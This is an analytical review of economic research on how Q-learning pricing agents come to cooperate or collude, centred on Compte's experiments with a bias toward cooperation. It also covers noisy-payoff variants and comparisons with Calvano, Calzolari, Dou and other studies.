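Escape is hard because a lone attempt at cooperation penalizes the agent that tries it and reinforces defection in its rival. The first agent loses 0.5, while the rival earns 2.5, which raises the rival's Q-value for defecting from 1 to about 1.04. Both agents have to try cooperating in the same round, which happens about once in 400 rounds when epsilon is 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.5, one such round raises the Q-value for cooperating from 0.925 to 0.9875, and a second raises it above 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, it would take nine such rounds, and each agent makes about 19 lone attempts between consecutive joint attempts. None of the runs at that learning rate escaped.

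Once the agents have escaped, their Q-values rise and play alternates between cooperative phases and what Compte calls disorganised phases. What matters is the gap between an agent's Q-value for cooperating and its Q-value for defecting, since the agent cooperates when the gap is positive. With both Q-values near 1.5 and a learning rate of 0.5, one round changes the gap as follows:

| What the agents do | Change in the gap |
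|---|---|
| Both cooperate | +0.0125 for each |
| Both defect | +0.0125 for each |
| Only one cooperates | −0.05 for the cooperator, −0.025 for the defector |

Mutual defection widens the gap because its payoff is only 1, less than the agents have come to expect, so their estimates of the value of defecting fall. The two agents' gaps always move in the same direction, but not always by the same amount. Eventually one gap turns negative before the other, and a disorganised phase begins.

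At first one agent defects while the other still cooperates, which pushes both gaps down until both are negative. The agent whose gap is nearer zero then alternates between cooperating and defecting, while the other keeps defecting. Each time the first agent cooperates alone, its gap takes four rounds of mutual defection to recover. Over those four rounds, the other agent's gap rises by more than it fell when the first agent cooperated, so the two gaps move closer. Eventually both hover just below zero, and if they turn positive in the same round, cooperation resumes.

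If the disorganised phase lasts too long, this recovery fails and the agents end up back in the trap. Each round of mutual defection also pulls the Q-values toward 1, and the closer they get, the less each round raises the gap. The increase is only 0.0025 per round when the Q-values have fallen to 1.1, and zero when they reach 1. With epsilon at 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.5, the agents spend 73 percent of rounds in mutual defection and 16 percent in mutual cooperation.

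### Related results for unbiased agents

The economists Banchio and Mantegazza, whose work Compte builds on, found more cooperation than this among unbiased agents, under different assumptions. They call their mechanism "spontaneous coupling". When one agent switches to defecting, it stops updating its Q-value for cooperating, so that estimate stays high. Its rival soon defects too, which makes defecting less profitable, and cooperation looks attractive to both again. From a good start, this can keep memoryless agents cooperating for a long time. But in their continuous-time approximation, the two agents never experiment at the same moment, so a pair that starts in mutual defection cannot escape. In Compte's version such a pair can escape, and at a learning rate of 0.5 and an epsilon of 0.1 it usually does so within 10,000 rounds.

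Xu and Zhao (2024) are more sceptical that such cooperation lasts. They show that in a broad class of symmetric games, including the prisoner's dilemma, only strict Nash equilibria are "stochastically stable", which roughly means that only they persist in the long run when random disturbances are very rare. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection. They conclude that algorithms collude because they have not learned enough, rather than because they have learned a strategy that sustains collusion. In *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, Dolgopolov (2024) finds that memoryless agents that stop experimenting once they have tried their options enough can end up either cooperating or defecting, depending on a formula that relates the learning rate to the payoffs. Neither result settles what happens in Compte's experiments, where each agent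 continues to choose at random in one round out of ten.

Agents with memory can also learn to cooperate. In *Self-play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) study agents that remember the previous round and train against copies of themselves. They prove that these agents learn win-stay-lose-shift instead of constant defection if their starting Q-values are optimistic enough, and they extend the proof to agents that keep exploring. This is stronger evidence than a set of simulations, but self-play removes the main obstacle in Compte's game. Copies that share the same estimates stay coordinated, so they don't have to learn to restore coordination after losing it.

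Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, drop that assumption. Their two agents learn separately, remember one round and explore at a constant rate, so they never settle on one strategy for good. The relevant measure is then how much of the time they spend cooperating. Meylahn and Schäfer predict this by comparing how easily random disturbances can dislodge win-stay-lose-shift and constant defection. For each strategy they find the situation in which the best and second-best actions have the closest Q-values, since that is where a run of bad luck is most likely to reverse the agent's preference. Cooperation should dominate when the discount factor is above

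2(T + P − R − S) / {(1 − ε)·[2(R − P) − ε(R + T − P − S)]}

where T is the lone defector's payoff, R the payoff from mutual cooperation, P that from mutual defection and S the lone cooperator's payoff. They tested the formula on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with ten starting points each and 200 million rounds per run. It separated mostly cooperative from mostly defecting cases well, with scores of 0.85 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and always predicting the same outcome scores at most 0.5.

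For Compte's payoffs and an epsilon of 0.1, the threshold is 2.78. A discount factor cannot exceed 1, so the formula predicts that even agents with a one-round memory would mostly defect in his game. It predicts the same for the two-price version of Calvano and colleagues' market, where the threshold is 1.56. Den Boer and colleagues found win-stay-lose-shift in 41 percent of their runs in that market, but their agents explored less and less, so a pair that reached it could stay there. Meylahn and Schäfer's simulations stop at a discount factor of 0.85, and their formula becomes less accurate as the discount factor rises, so its prediction for values like 0.95 is an extrapolation. Still, in both games persistent exploration seems to favour defection unless something else counteracts it.

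### Adding the bias

Compte then gave each agent one of five biases toward cooperation, from 0 to 0.08, and kept the learning rate at 0.5, the discount factor at 0.95 and epsilon at 0.1. For each pair of biases he again ran 90 simulations of 10,000 rounds, starting close to mutual defection. The first agent's bias comes first in this table:

| Biases | Both cooperate | Only the first cooperates | Only the second cooperates | Both defect |
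|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 16% | 6% | 6% | 73% |
| 0.04 and 0 | 50% | 9% | 5% | 35% |
| 0.04 and 0.04 | 74% | 7% | 7% | 12% |
| 0.08 and 0 | 19% | 50% | 4% | 26% |

A bias of 0.04 in one agent triples the amount of mutual cooperation. The same bias in both agents makes mutual cooperation the norm and eliminates long spells of defection. The agents still go through disorganised phases, but these end before the Q-values have fallen far.

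A bias of just 0.04 reduces the number of joint trials of cooperation the agents need to escape the trap from two to one, because 0.9875 + 0.04 is already above 1. The bias also makes cooperation easier to maintain. Without it, cooperation eventually breaks down, because an agent that experiments long enough finds that defecting is slightly better even against a steady cooperator.

An agent's Q-value for defecting exceeds its Q-value for cooperating by 0.025 against a steady cooperator and by 0.075 against a steady defector, so the agent reciprocates if its bias toward cooperation lies between these two amounts. Of the five biases that Compte tried, only 0.04 and 0.06 lie in this range.

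### Why 0.04 and 0.06 are equilibria

More cooperation is no surprise if someone builds agents to cooperate. The more important question is whether a seller would choose such an agent for its own profit. Compte calculated the average payoff of each bias against each of the others:

| Own bias | Rival 0 | Rival 0.02 | Rival 0.04 | Rival 0.06 | Rival 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16 | 1.41 | 1.56 | 1.66 | **1.89** |
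| 0.02 | 1.38 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.77 | 1.84 |
| 0.04 | **1.45** | **1.63** | **1.74** | 1.80 | 1.87 |
| 0.06 | 1.40 | 1.57 | 1.69 | **1.81** | 1.88 |
| 0.08 | 0.50 | 1.19 | 1.49 | 1.69 | 1.87 |

The highest payoff in each column, in bold, marks the best bias against that rival. The best response to a bias of 0.04 is also 0.04, and the best response to 0.06 is 0.06, so the equilibria are the two cases where both agents have a bias of 0.04 or both have 0.06. Two unbiased agents are not an equilibrium, because either could raise its payoff from 1.16 to 1.45 by adopting a bias of 0.04.

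A seller that adopts this bias alone helps its rival more than itself. It cooperates while its rival defects in 9 percent of rounds, and defects while its rival cooperates in only 5 percent, so it earns 1.45 while the unbiased rival earns 1.56. It still earns much more than it did without the bias, because it gains much more from the extra mutual cooperation than it loses to the rival.

This stops being true at a bias of 0.08. An agent with that bias earns 0.50 against an unbiased rival, less than the 1 it would get from mutual defection, while the rival earns 1.89. The biased agent cooperates alone in half of all rounds, and mutual cooperation falls to 19 percent. The drop between 0.06 and 0.08 is abrupt because an agent with a bias above 0.075 goes on cooperating even if the rival keeps defecting.

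The same calculation predicts the drop in another of Compte's examples. When he raised the lone cooperator's payoff from −0.5 to 0.5, the difference against a steady defector shrank to 0.025. Against an unbiased rival, an agent with a bias of 0.02 then earned 1.38 over 10,000 rounds, and one with a bias of 0.04 earned 0.64.

The equilibrium at 0.06 is fragile because it depends on a payoff of 1.81 instead of 1.80, a difference small enough to be chance. When Compte extended the runs to 100,000 rounds, the best choice against a bias of 0.06 became 0.04, and the equilibria moved to 0.02 and 0.04. These also depend on differences of 0.01. The gain from adopting some bias rather than none is much larger. In the longer runs, adopting a bias of 0.04 against an unbiased rival raised an agent's payoff from 1.20 to 1.55. The evidence for some bias in this region is therefore much stronger than the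 evidence for any exact value.

### Where the incentive weakens

The result depends on the learning rate, the payoffs and the length of the runs, as Compte's further tests show:

| Learning rate | Lone cooperator's payoff | Rounds | Payoff to two unbiased agents | Equilibrium bias for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 10,000 | 1.16 | 0.04 or 0.06 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 100,000 | 1.20 | 0.02 or 0.04 |
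| 0.1 | −0.5 | 100,000 | 1.00 | 0 or 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 1.28 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 100,000 | 1.83 | 0 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, unbiased agents never leave mutual defection, even in 100,000 rounds, and biasing only one of them doesn't change this. If one agent adopts a bias of 0.06 while its rival has none, its payoff falls slightly, from 1.002 to 0.982. If both adopt it, each earns 1.90. Compte suggests that sellers would probably end up at the equilibrium where both are biased because it is risk dominant, meaning that the bias is the safer choice for a seller unsure what its rival will do. Against a rival equally likely to have a bias of 0 or 0.06, an agent would earn 1.44 on average with a bias of 0.06 and 1.01 with none. This argument is reasonable for a seller that knows the payoffs, but one that tries out one change at a time would see a small loss and return to having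 no bias.

At a learning rate of 0.2, the incentive to move away from zero bias is barely positive. A bias of 0.06 in one agent raises mutual cooperation from 0 to 6 percent, compared with 16 to 53 percent at a learning rate of 0.5. This matters for pricing because 0.5 is a very fast learning rate, and Calvano and colleagues mostly used 0.15.

The shallow trap, where a lone cooperator earns 0.5 instead of losing 0.5, is a different kind of exception. Defecting is worth 0.025 more than cooperating against both a steady defector and a steady cooperator, so no bias can make an agent cooperate with one and defect against the other. Over 10,000 rounds, a bias of 0.02 still raises an agent's earnings because it shortens the initial spell of defection. Over 100,000 rounds, that spell hardly matters, and if only one agent adopts the bias, it earns 1.73 instead of 1.83. This doesn't bring competition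 back, because the bias is unprofitable only when unbiased agents already cooperate so well, earning 1.83 each out of a possible 2.

Compte also allowed a bias of 0.02 toward defection. A single agent with this bias eliminates most of the cooperation. Against an unbiased rival, both agents' payoffs fall to 1.02 in the long runs at a learning rate of 0.5. Against a rival with a bias of 0.04 toward cooperation, the agent earns 1.10, but it would have earned 1.77 by matching the rival's bias. It benefits from its bias toward defection only against a rival with a bias of 0.08 toward cooperation, where it earns 2.02.

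Two agents that both lean toward defection have little reason to change, however. If one switches to a bias of 0.04 toward cooperation, its payoff rises only from 1.01 to 1.04. Its rival would then gain a lot by following, but the first gain is so small that a seller could easily miss it. Sellers that start out tough may therefore stay that way, even though no pair of tough agents is an equilibrium in this version of the game.

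### Could sellers find these biases?

Compte does not model how sellers choose their biases. He assumes they can compare a few by experience, much as companies A/B test their software. In the main example, a seller that starts with zero bias does best by moving to 0.04, and its rival then does best by moving to 0.04 as well. Neither needs to know the other's payoffs or communicate with the other.

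Compte adds in the abstract of a May 2025 version, titled *Learned Collusion*, that sellers can easily learn stable biases without a tacit agreement. He selects among the biases using a method from his earlier work *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023), in which agents choose better options more often as they gain experience, but their accuracy stops improving at the point where their responses to each other would no longer settle down. The payoff table gives some support to the idea that learning is easy. An inexperienced seller that faces each of the five biases equally often would earn an average of 1.70 with a bias of 0.04, compared with 1.54 with no bias and 1.35 with a bias of 0.08. It would therefore have a reason to adopt a moderate bias even against a very unpredictable rival.

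A real seller would have a harder time than these averages suggest. At one round per hour, 10,000 rounds take about 14 months, and each figure in the table is the average of 90 such runs. A firm would see only one run, in which long phases of cooperation and defection alternate partly by chance. Its rival would also have to keep the same bias throughout the test. A firm that judges its agent by whether it beats the competition will draw the wrong conclusion, because the first seller to adopt the bias earns less than its rival. These problems would be smaller if firms could test agents in realistic simulations, or if one software supplier compared results across many markets.

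Sellers might also abandon biased Q-learning for another strategy, the simplest being always to defect. Against an agent with a bias of 0.04, this earns only about 1.08 per round, because the biased agent soon defects too, except when it experiments. The option of always defecting therefore doesn't break the equilibrium.

A subtler rival might do better by defecting at random in a quarter of rounds and cooperating in the rest. In the long run, the biased agent's Q-value for defecting would settle 0.0375 above its Q-value for cooperating, just within the 0.04 that the bias covers. If the agent kept cooperating, the rival would earn about 2.01 per round, more than the 1.74 it gets at the equilibrium. At a learning rate of 0.5 this would probably fail, because a single round of cooperating while the rival defects lowers the agent's Q-value for cooperating by about 0.04 and could set off a spell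 of defection. With slower learning the Q-values fluctuate less, so a rival could defect more often without setting off such a spell. Compte does not test strategies of this kind.

In simulations with unbiased agents, Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, find that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit Q-learners that appear to collude. They argue that better algorithms may in some situations reduce the problem of high prices. No one has yet tested whether a moderate bias makes a Q-learner easier or harder to exploit. The bias slows the agent's response when a rival defects, but it also lets the pair return to cooperation sooner, which gives the rival more to lose.

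## Noisy profits and hidden actions: whether the bias still works

So far, an agent's payoff in Compte's game has depended only on what the two agents did. A real seller's sales also change for other reasons, and it often can't see what its rivals charge. In standard theory, this makes collusion harder. A seller that retaliates whenever its sales drop may start a price war when no rival has undercut it, but if it ignores the drop, a rival can undercut it without being punished.

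Economists often analyse this problem with a 1984 model by Edward Green and Robert Porter. In the model, firms start a price war whenever the market price falls below a threshold and end it after several rounds. They must do this even when weak demand caused the fall, because otherwise a firm could cheat and blame weak demand. These wars reduce profits, and the firms can coordinate them only because they all see the same market price.

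This reasoning doesn't apply directly to memoryless agents with an action bias, but noise still affects their Q-values.

### Random payoffs without a bias

In another version of the prisoner's dilemma, Compte makes each round a success or a failure. A success is worth 5 to an agent and a failure is worth nothing. Cooperating reduces an agent's payoff by 2.5 whether the round succeeds or fails. The chance of success is 90 percent if both agents cooperate, 50 percent if one does and 20 percent if neither does. The average payoffs are the same as in the main example, except that a lone cooperator gets 0 instead of −0.5. An agent can infer little about its rival from a single payoff, because if it defects and earns 5, its rival may have cooperated or it may just have been lucky.

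With shared shocks, both agents succeed or fail together. With independent shocks, each has its own draw. Compte set the learning rate at 0.1 and ran unbiased agents for 200,000 rounds at each level of exploration:

| Exploration (epsilon) | Both cooperate, shared shocks | Both cooperate, independent shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 8% |
| 0.15 | 15% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 8% | 7% |
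| 0.25 | 6% | 6% |

Shared shocks help the agents escape the Q-trap, because a run of failures can make defecting look bad to both of them at once. Without noise, they would have to experiment together repeatedly, which happens too rarely at this learning rate.

Suppose both agents are defecting, with Q-values of 1 for defecting and 0.95 for cooperating. Each failure lowers the Q-value for defecting by half a percent, so after eleven failures in a row an agent prefers to cooperate. When both agents defect, the chance that the next eleven draws are all failures is about 9 percent. If the shocks are shared, both agents then switch together. If the shocks are independent, the chance that both agents have such a run at the same time is below 1 percent. These figures understate the chance of escape, because longer runs with a few successes can also end mutual defection, but they show how much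 harder escape is with independent shocks.

As in the version without noise, an agent that switches to cooperating alone soon goes back to defecting. Compte found that the median time until at least one agent prefers cooperating was 17 rounds with independent shocks and 23 with shared ones, but when shocks are independent, the other agent is usually still defecting at that point. Spells of cooperation last about equally long with either kind of shock, and the difference comes almost entirely from longer spells of defection when shocks are independent.

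Compte also attributes the difference to the lower chance that both agents get a good draw. That can't be right for mutual defection, where a good draw makes defecting look better, so simultaneous bad draws are what matter.

With shared shocks, more exploration reduces cooperation. The agents no longer need joint experiments to escape, and each time one agent experiments alone, their estimates move further apart, so they are less likely to switch together.

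### Random payoffs with a bias

Compte then let each agent have one of seven biases toward cooperation, from 0 to 0.12, with epsilon at 0.1. When both agents had the same bias, each earned on average:

| Bias of both agents | Shared shocks | Independent shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.27 | 1.12 |
| 0.02 | 1.44 | 1.31 |
| 0.04 | 1.60 | 1.56 |
| 0.06 | 1.77 | 1.78 |
| 0.08 | 1.87 | 1.88 |

The disadvantage of independent shocks shrinks as the bias grows and disappears at 0.06. The calculation above explains why. With a bias of 0.04, an agent at the bottom of the trap needs only three failures in a row to start cooperating. Even with independent shocks, both agents have such a run at once about a quarter of the time. With a bias of 0.06, an agent in that position already prefers to cooperate, without any failures.

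An agent like this should be easy to exploit, and it does somewhat worse against an unbiased rival than an unbiased agent would. With shared shocks, it earns 1.19 against that rival with a bias of 0.06, 1.00 with 0.08 and 0.49 with 0.12. Its profit falls more gradually than in the main example, where it drops suddenly. A success leaves a Q-value 0.025 higher than a failure would, so an agent's choices no longer flip at an exact level of bias.

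Compte finds equilibria at biases of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 in both versions. By his reported payoffs, 0.02 is also an equilibrium with shared shocks, though only by a margin of 0.01. When the rival's bias is 0.10, a seller does better with no bias than by matching it. With shared shocks, the seller earns 1.94 with no bias and 1.90 if it matches.

The weak point is the first step, when the seller's rival is still unbiased. A bias of 0.04 then raises the seller's payoff from 1.27 to 1.32 with shared shocks and from 1.12 to 1.15 with independent ones, but a bias of 0.02 adds only 0.01 in either case. Compte gives no margins of error, but he reports the payoff of two unbiased agents twice, from separate simulations, and the figures differ by 0.01 with both kinds of shock. A gain of 0.01 could therefore be simulation error. The gains of 0.03 and 0.05 are probably real, since they are larger and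 there is one for each kind of shock, but two repeated figures are not much evidence of how large the error is.

The same doubt applies to the exact list of equilibria. With shared shocks, for instance, biases of 0.04 and 0.06 both earn 1.60 against a rival with a bias of 0.04. But the gain when both agents have a bias, from 1.12 to 1.56 or more, is far too large to be chance.

A firm would have trouble finding the first step from experience. Payoffs in this game have a standard deviation of about 2 per round, so to detect a gain of 0.03 with reasonable confidence, a firm would need about 36,000 rounds with each setting. At one round an hour, that is about four years per setting. This estimate is optimistic because it treats the rounds as independent, when cooperation and defection actually come in long spells.

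The second seller has a much stronger incentive to adopt a bias. Once its rival has a bias of 0.04, it gains 0.11 by matching it with shared shocks and 0.25 with independent ones. Whether both sellers become biased therefore depends largely on whether one already has a bias for some other reason, such as how a developer trained its agent. If neither does, they could stay unbiased for a long time, even though both would be better off with a bias.

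### Unbiased agents that remember prices

Agents with a memory can respond to noise more directly. In *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021) adapted Green and Porter's model for Q-learners, keeping the learning settings from their well-known duopoly experiment. Two firms choose how much to produce, and the market price is a demand level minus their total output. The demand level is 290 or 310, with equal probability. An agent sees only the last price, so if the price is 20 lower than expected, it can't tell whether demand was low or the rival produced 20 extra units.

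They compared these agents with ones that could see both firms' past outputs. The profit gains were:

| Demand level | Agents see both outputs | Agents see only the price |
|---|---|---|
| Always 300 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 290 or 310 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Five levels from 250 to 350 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

When demand is fixed, hiding the outputs raises profits. The price still reveals total output, and an agent that remembers only the price has 555 Q-values to learn instead of 3,375. Hiding the outputs lowers profits only when demand is random. With the smaller shocks, Calzolari and colleagues estimate the harm from imperfect monitoring at about 0.09, after allowing for the effect of the smaller Q-table. With the larger shocks, they estimate roughly twice that.

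Profits stayed high under most other changes too. The profit gain was 0.73 with three firms and 0.67 with four. It rose to 0.87 when good and bad demand tended to persist from one round to the next. Pairing the trained agents with new rivals cut the profit gain from 0.75 to about 0.40, but it passed 0.60 again within a few thousand rounds.

The agents remember only one round, so they can't count how long a price war has lasted. On average, they produce more after a low price, but not enough to keep the price down. As the price recovers, they cut their output and the war gradually ends. Calzolari and colleagues found such wars after a forced increase in one firm's output and after weak demand, as Green and Porter's theory requires. They describe this as genuine collusion, though their evidence for punishment has the same limits as in their earlier work.

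Both firms in this experiment see the same price and face the same demand. Firm-specific shocks were left to later research, so the results don't cover the independent shocks that nearly eliminated cooperation among Compte's unbiased agents.

*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) studies a different kind of uncertainty. Demand varies at random, but both sellers learn its current level before they set prices. They sell identical products and remember past prices and demand. Uncertainty about why sales fell is no longer the main problem, but undercutting becomes more tempting when demand is high, because the seller with the lower price wins a larger market.

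Patient agents charged more when demand was high. Less patient ones charged less when demand was high, as a 1986 theory by Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner predicts, because high prices in a boom would have made undercutting too attractive. Both kinds earned more than the competitive profit. Compared with agents trained at a fixed level of demand, the patient ones earned less and the impatient ones more.

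Ye also removed parts of the agents' memory. Without past demand, an agent struggles to tell whether an earlier price change was a response to demand or an attempt to undercut, and more pairs settled on one price for all conditions. Without past prices, the impatient agents, which gave relatively little weight to future profits, always ended up at the competitive price, but patient agents could still learn to charge high prices that rose with demand. According to Ye, an earlier experiment by Gonzalo Ballestero found that algorithms can also learn to collude when costs are random and sellers take turns setting prices.

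### High profits from learning errors

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) prove that enough noise makes punishment impossible in a simulated financial market, then show that Q-learning agents earn high profits in it anyway. In most of their simulations, two speculators know what an asset will be worth and decide how much to trade. The more they trade, the more the price moves against them, so colluding means trading less. Other traders buy and sell at random, which makes the price a noisy signal of what the speculators did.

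When there was little random trading, the profit gain was about 0.75, but profits were only about 10 percent higher than under competition. The speculators ignored small price movements and traded aggressively after large ones, much as in Green and Porter's theory. When Dou and colleagues removed the last price from the agents' memory, the profit gain fell to zero.

As random trading increased, the profit gain first fell and then rose again. At the high level of random trading, the researchers forced one speculator to trade more for a round. This cost the other speculator money, but on average that speculator didn't change its trading in the following rounds, so punishment can't explain the high profits.

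Dou and colleagues attribute the agents' cautious trading to a learning error. If an agent trades aggressively and has bad luck, the Q-value of that trade falls. The agent then avoids the trade, so the estimate stays too low. If the agent has good luck, it repeats the trade, and further experience corrects the estimate. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck. Aggressive trades have the most variable profits, so they are the ones the agents are most likely to abandon, and both agents end up trading cautiously.

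This source of high profits largely disappears when the learning rate is very close to zero, because each Q-value then averages over many rounds. It also gives a speculator a reason to switch to a more accurate algorithm while its rival keeps the old one. An equilibrium bias is more stable, since neither seller gains by choosing a different bias. However, when Dou and colleagues let the agents choose their own learning rates, the agents could settle on high ones, which kept both agents' profits high.

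One likely reason the same error didn't help Compte's unbiased agents is that they never stop experimenting, so they keep retrying actions they have abandoned. In the trading experiment, exploration fades to zero.

It is also unclear whether the error would raise prices in an ordinary product market. If chance adds or removes the same number of customers at every price, profit varies most at high prices because each sale earns more. The agents would then tend to abandon high prices. If chance instead changes sales by the same percentage at every price, a price cut that raises profit also makes it more variable, so the error would make the agents less likely to undercut.

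These results matter for a possible remedy that Calzolari and colleagues discuss, which is to withhold information about rivals' prices or outputs from the algorithms. This worked in the trading market with little noise, where the agents needed the last price to punish each other. It would not by itself stop agents that need to know only their own profits. Compte's biased agents never use a rival's price to choose an action or update a Q-value, and a firm choosing between biases needs to compare only its own earnings.

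## A bias toward higher prices in Calvano's market

Compte's agents have had only two actions so far. A seller with more prices to choose from can undercut its rival slightly, which might undo the effect of a small bias. Compte therefore tested the bias in a version of Calvano and colleagues' duopoly.

He gave each seller seven prices, from 1.4 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1. The agents have no memory, and they pick a price at random in 10 percent of rounds throughout each run. The initial Q-values are 2 for the lowest price and 1.8 for every other price, which makes collusion less likely at the start. The learning rate is 0.1, the discount factor is 0.95, and each result is the average of eight runs of 100,000 rounds.

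On this list, 1.4 is the Nash price and 1.9 the monopoly price. Compte reports profits at ten times the values that the demand formula gives, which makes no difference to the profit gains:

| | Profit per seller | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the Nash price | 1.97 | 0 |
| Two unbiased agents | 2.25 | 0.18 |
| Both with the equilibrium bias | 3.0 | 0.66 |
| Both at the monopoly price | 3.53 | 1 |

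The equilibrium bias raises profits by a third, even though it is small relative to the Q-values. Each price gets a bonus of 0.03 times the profit a seller would earn if its rival charged the same price. The bonus for the monopoly price is therefore only 0.03 × (3.53 − 1.97), or about 0.05, larger than the bonus for the Nash price, while the Q-values lie between 2 and 3.

After the effect of the unfavourable start wears off, both biased agents charge 1.8 in 40 percent of rounds, 1.9 in 20 percent and 1.7 in 6 percent. In the other 34 percent, their prices differ or match at some other level. Random trials alone would break up a matching pair in about 16 percent of rounds, so they account for just under half of that 34 percent.

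### Why unbiased agents stay at the lowest price

Two unbiased agents spend 60 percent of the time both charging 1.4. The demand formula and the update rule explain why. Suppose the rival always charges 1.4. In the table below, the third column shows what a seller would earn at each price, and the fourth shows how far that price's Q-value would settle below the Q-value of 1.4. The last column shows how much larger a bonus a bias of 0.03 gives that price than it gives 1.4.

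| Price | Profit if the rival matches it | Profit against a rival at 1.4 | Q-value shortfall | Extra bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.44 | 1.74 | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| 1.6 | 2.87 | 1.36 | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| 1.7 | 3.23 | 0.97 | 0.050 | 0.038 |
| 1.8 | 3.48 | 0.65 | 0.066 | 0.045 |
| 1.9 | 3.53 | 0.42 | 0.078 | 0.047 |
| 2.0 | 3.33 | 0.26 | 0.086 | 0.041 |

A move to a higher price fails if only one agent makes it, as it did in the prisoner's dilemma. One agent may come to prefer 1.5, for instance because it tried that price when its rival happened to be trying 1.8. The rival's profit at 1.4 then rises from 1.97 to 2.54, which strengthens the rival's preference for 1.4.

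A large joint move is even less likely than in the prisoner's dilemma, because there are more prices to choose from. Both agents try 1.8 in the same round only about once in 4,900 rounds. Starting from the shortfall in the table, they would need six such rounds to prefer 1.8 to 1.4, and each agent would try 1.8 alone about 70 times between joint trials.

The bias gives 1.5 a bonus larger than the shortfall, so a biased agent prefers 1.5 to 1.4 even if its rival stays at 1.4, and two biased agents don't stay there. The bias also makes 1.8 attractive after two joint trials instead of six. Once prices are high, the agents still go through disorganised phases like those in the prisoner's dilemma, in which each switches between prices above and below 1.7. According to Compte, these phases are too short to start a lasting price war, whereas without the bias they lead to long spells at 1.4.

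But the bias is too small to hold prices at 1.8 by itself. Against a rival that always charged 1.8, a seller would earn 4.31 at 1.6 and 3.48 at 1.8. The Q-value of 1.6 would settle 0.042 above that of 1.8, and the bias offsets only 0.018 of that difference. If both agents knew exactly what each price earned against a rival whose price stayed fixed, a bias of 0.03 would support matching prices of 1.5 or 1.6. The agents charge more than that because their rivals change prices. When one undercuts, the other's estimates for high prices fall, and undercutting stops being profitable before the first agent has learned to prefer it permanently. So the high prices depend on the agents' imperfect learning as well as on the bias.

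### What a seller gains by adopting the bias

Compte let each seller choose among six biases, from 0 to 0.05. These are a seller's average profits against an unbiased rival and against one with the equilibrium bias:

| Own bias | Rival 0 | Rival 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 2.2 | 2.85 |
| 0.01 | 2.56 | 2.77 |
| 0.02 | 2.53 | 2.96 |
| 0.03 | 2.72 | 3.01 |
| 0.04 | 2.67 | 2.96 |
| 0.05 | 2.51 | 2.88 |

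If only one seller adopts a bias of 0.03, it gains about 0.5 per round, or more than a fifth of its profit. As in the prisoner's dilemma, its unbiased rival benefits even more and earns 2.85. Even a bias of 0.01 produces most of the seller's gain. The incentive to be the first to adopt a bias is much stronger here than in the game with noisy payoffs, where doing so added at most 0.05 to profits of just over 1.

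If Compte leaves out the first 20,000 rounds, the equilibrium bias falls to 0.02 and profit rises to 3.14, a profit gain of 0.75. He attributes the higher profit to excluding the time agents need to build up high prices from a bad start.

That can't be the whole explanation. Two sellers with a bias of 0.02 earned 2.83 over the full runs and 3.14 over the last 80,000 rounds. If both figures came from the same runs, the sellers would have averaged only 1.59 in the first 20,000 rounds. But no pair of prices on the list gives two sellers an average of less than 1.97. The figures must come from separate simulations, and chance must account for at least 0.07 of the gap between them.

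That error is larger than the margins that determine the equilibrium. When the rival's bias is 0.03, a bias of 0.03 does only 0.05 better than a bias of 0.02 or 0.04, and over the last 80,000 rounds it does 0.01 worse than a bias of 0.02. So eight runs are too few to identify the equilibrium bias. They are probably enough to show that sellers would want some bias, since the gain from the first step is about seven times the error.

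The learning rate is also in doubt, because Compte's text gives it as 0.1 but the caption above the profits gives 0.5. The caption also mentions a payoff that exists only in the prisoner's dilemma, so he probably copied the caption from an earlier table by mistake. The rate is worth checking because a higher one greatly strengthened the incentive to adopt a bias in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Comparison with the 2020 experiment

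Compte's equilibrium profit gain of 0.66 is lower than the 0.85 that Calvano and colleagues found without any bias. But this doesn't mean that biased agents collude less, because the two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Calvano and colleagues | Compte |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Both prices from the last round | None |
| Exploration | Fades toward zero | 10 percent throughout |
| Prices | 15, from below Nash to above monopoly | 7, the lowest being the Nash price |
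| Product differentiation (smaller means closer substitutes) | 0.25 | 0.167 |
| Starting Q-values | Long-run profit against a random rival | Favour the lowest price |
| Profit measured | After behaviour settles | Over the whole run |
| Runs | 1,000 | 8 |

In their online appendix, Calvano and colleagues varied several of these features one at a time. Making the products closer substitutes, at Compte's level of differentiation, hardly changed the profit gain, which was about 0.84. The profit gain fell to 0.73 when they based the initial Q-values on a rival that always charges the Nash price, and to 0.61 when they extended the price list down to just below cost. Removing the agents' memory had the largest effect, lowering the profit gain to 0.185.

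This last figure is almost the same as the 0.18 of Compte's unbiased agents mostly by coincidence, because the two profit gains have different zero points. With closer substitutes, the true Nash price is about 1.33, which isn't on Compte's list, so his sellers can't compete all the way down to it. If we measured from the true Nash profit, as Calvano and colleagues do, a pair that always charged 1.4 would already have a profit gain of about 0.18, while the unbiased agents would have about 0.32 and the biased ones about 0.72.

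The memoryless agents in the 2020 paper also gave no weight to future profits. This greatly reduces the effect of a bias, although in theory it makes no difference without one, since an agent that can't react to its rival gains nothing from patience. Against a rival at 1.4, the Q-values of the prices 1.4 and 1.5 differ by only 0.012 at a discount factor of 0.95, which is less than a bias of 0.03. At a discount factor of zero they would differ by the full 0.23, and the same bias would cover only a small part of that.

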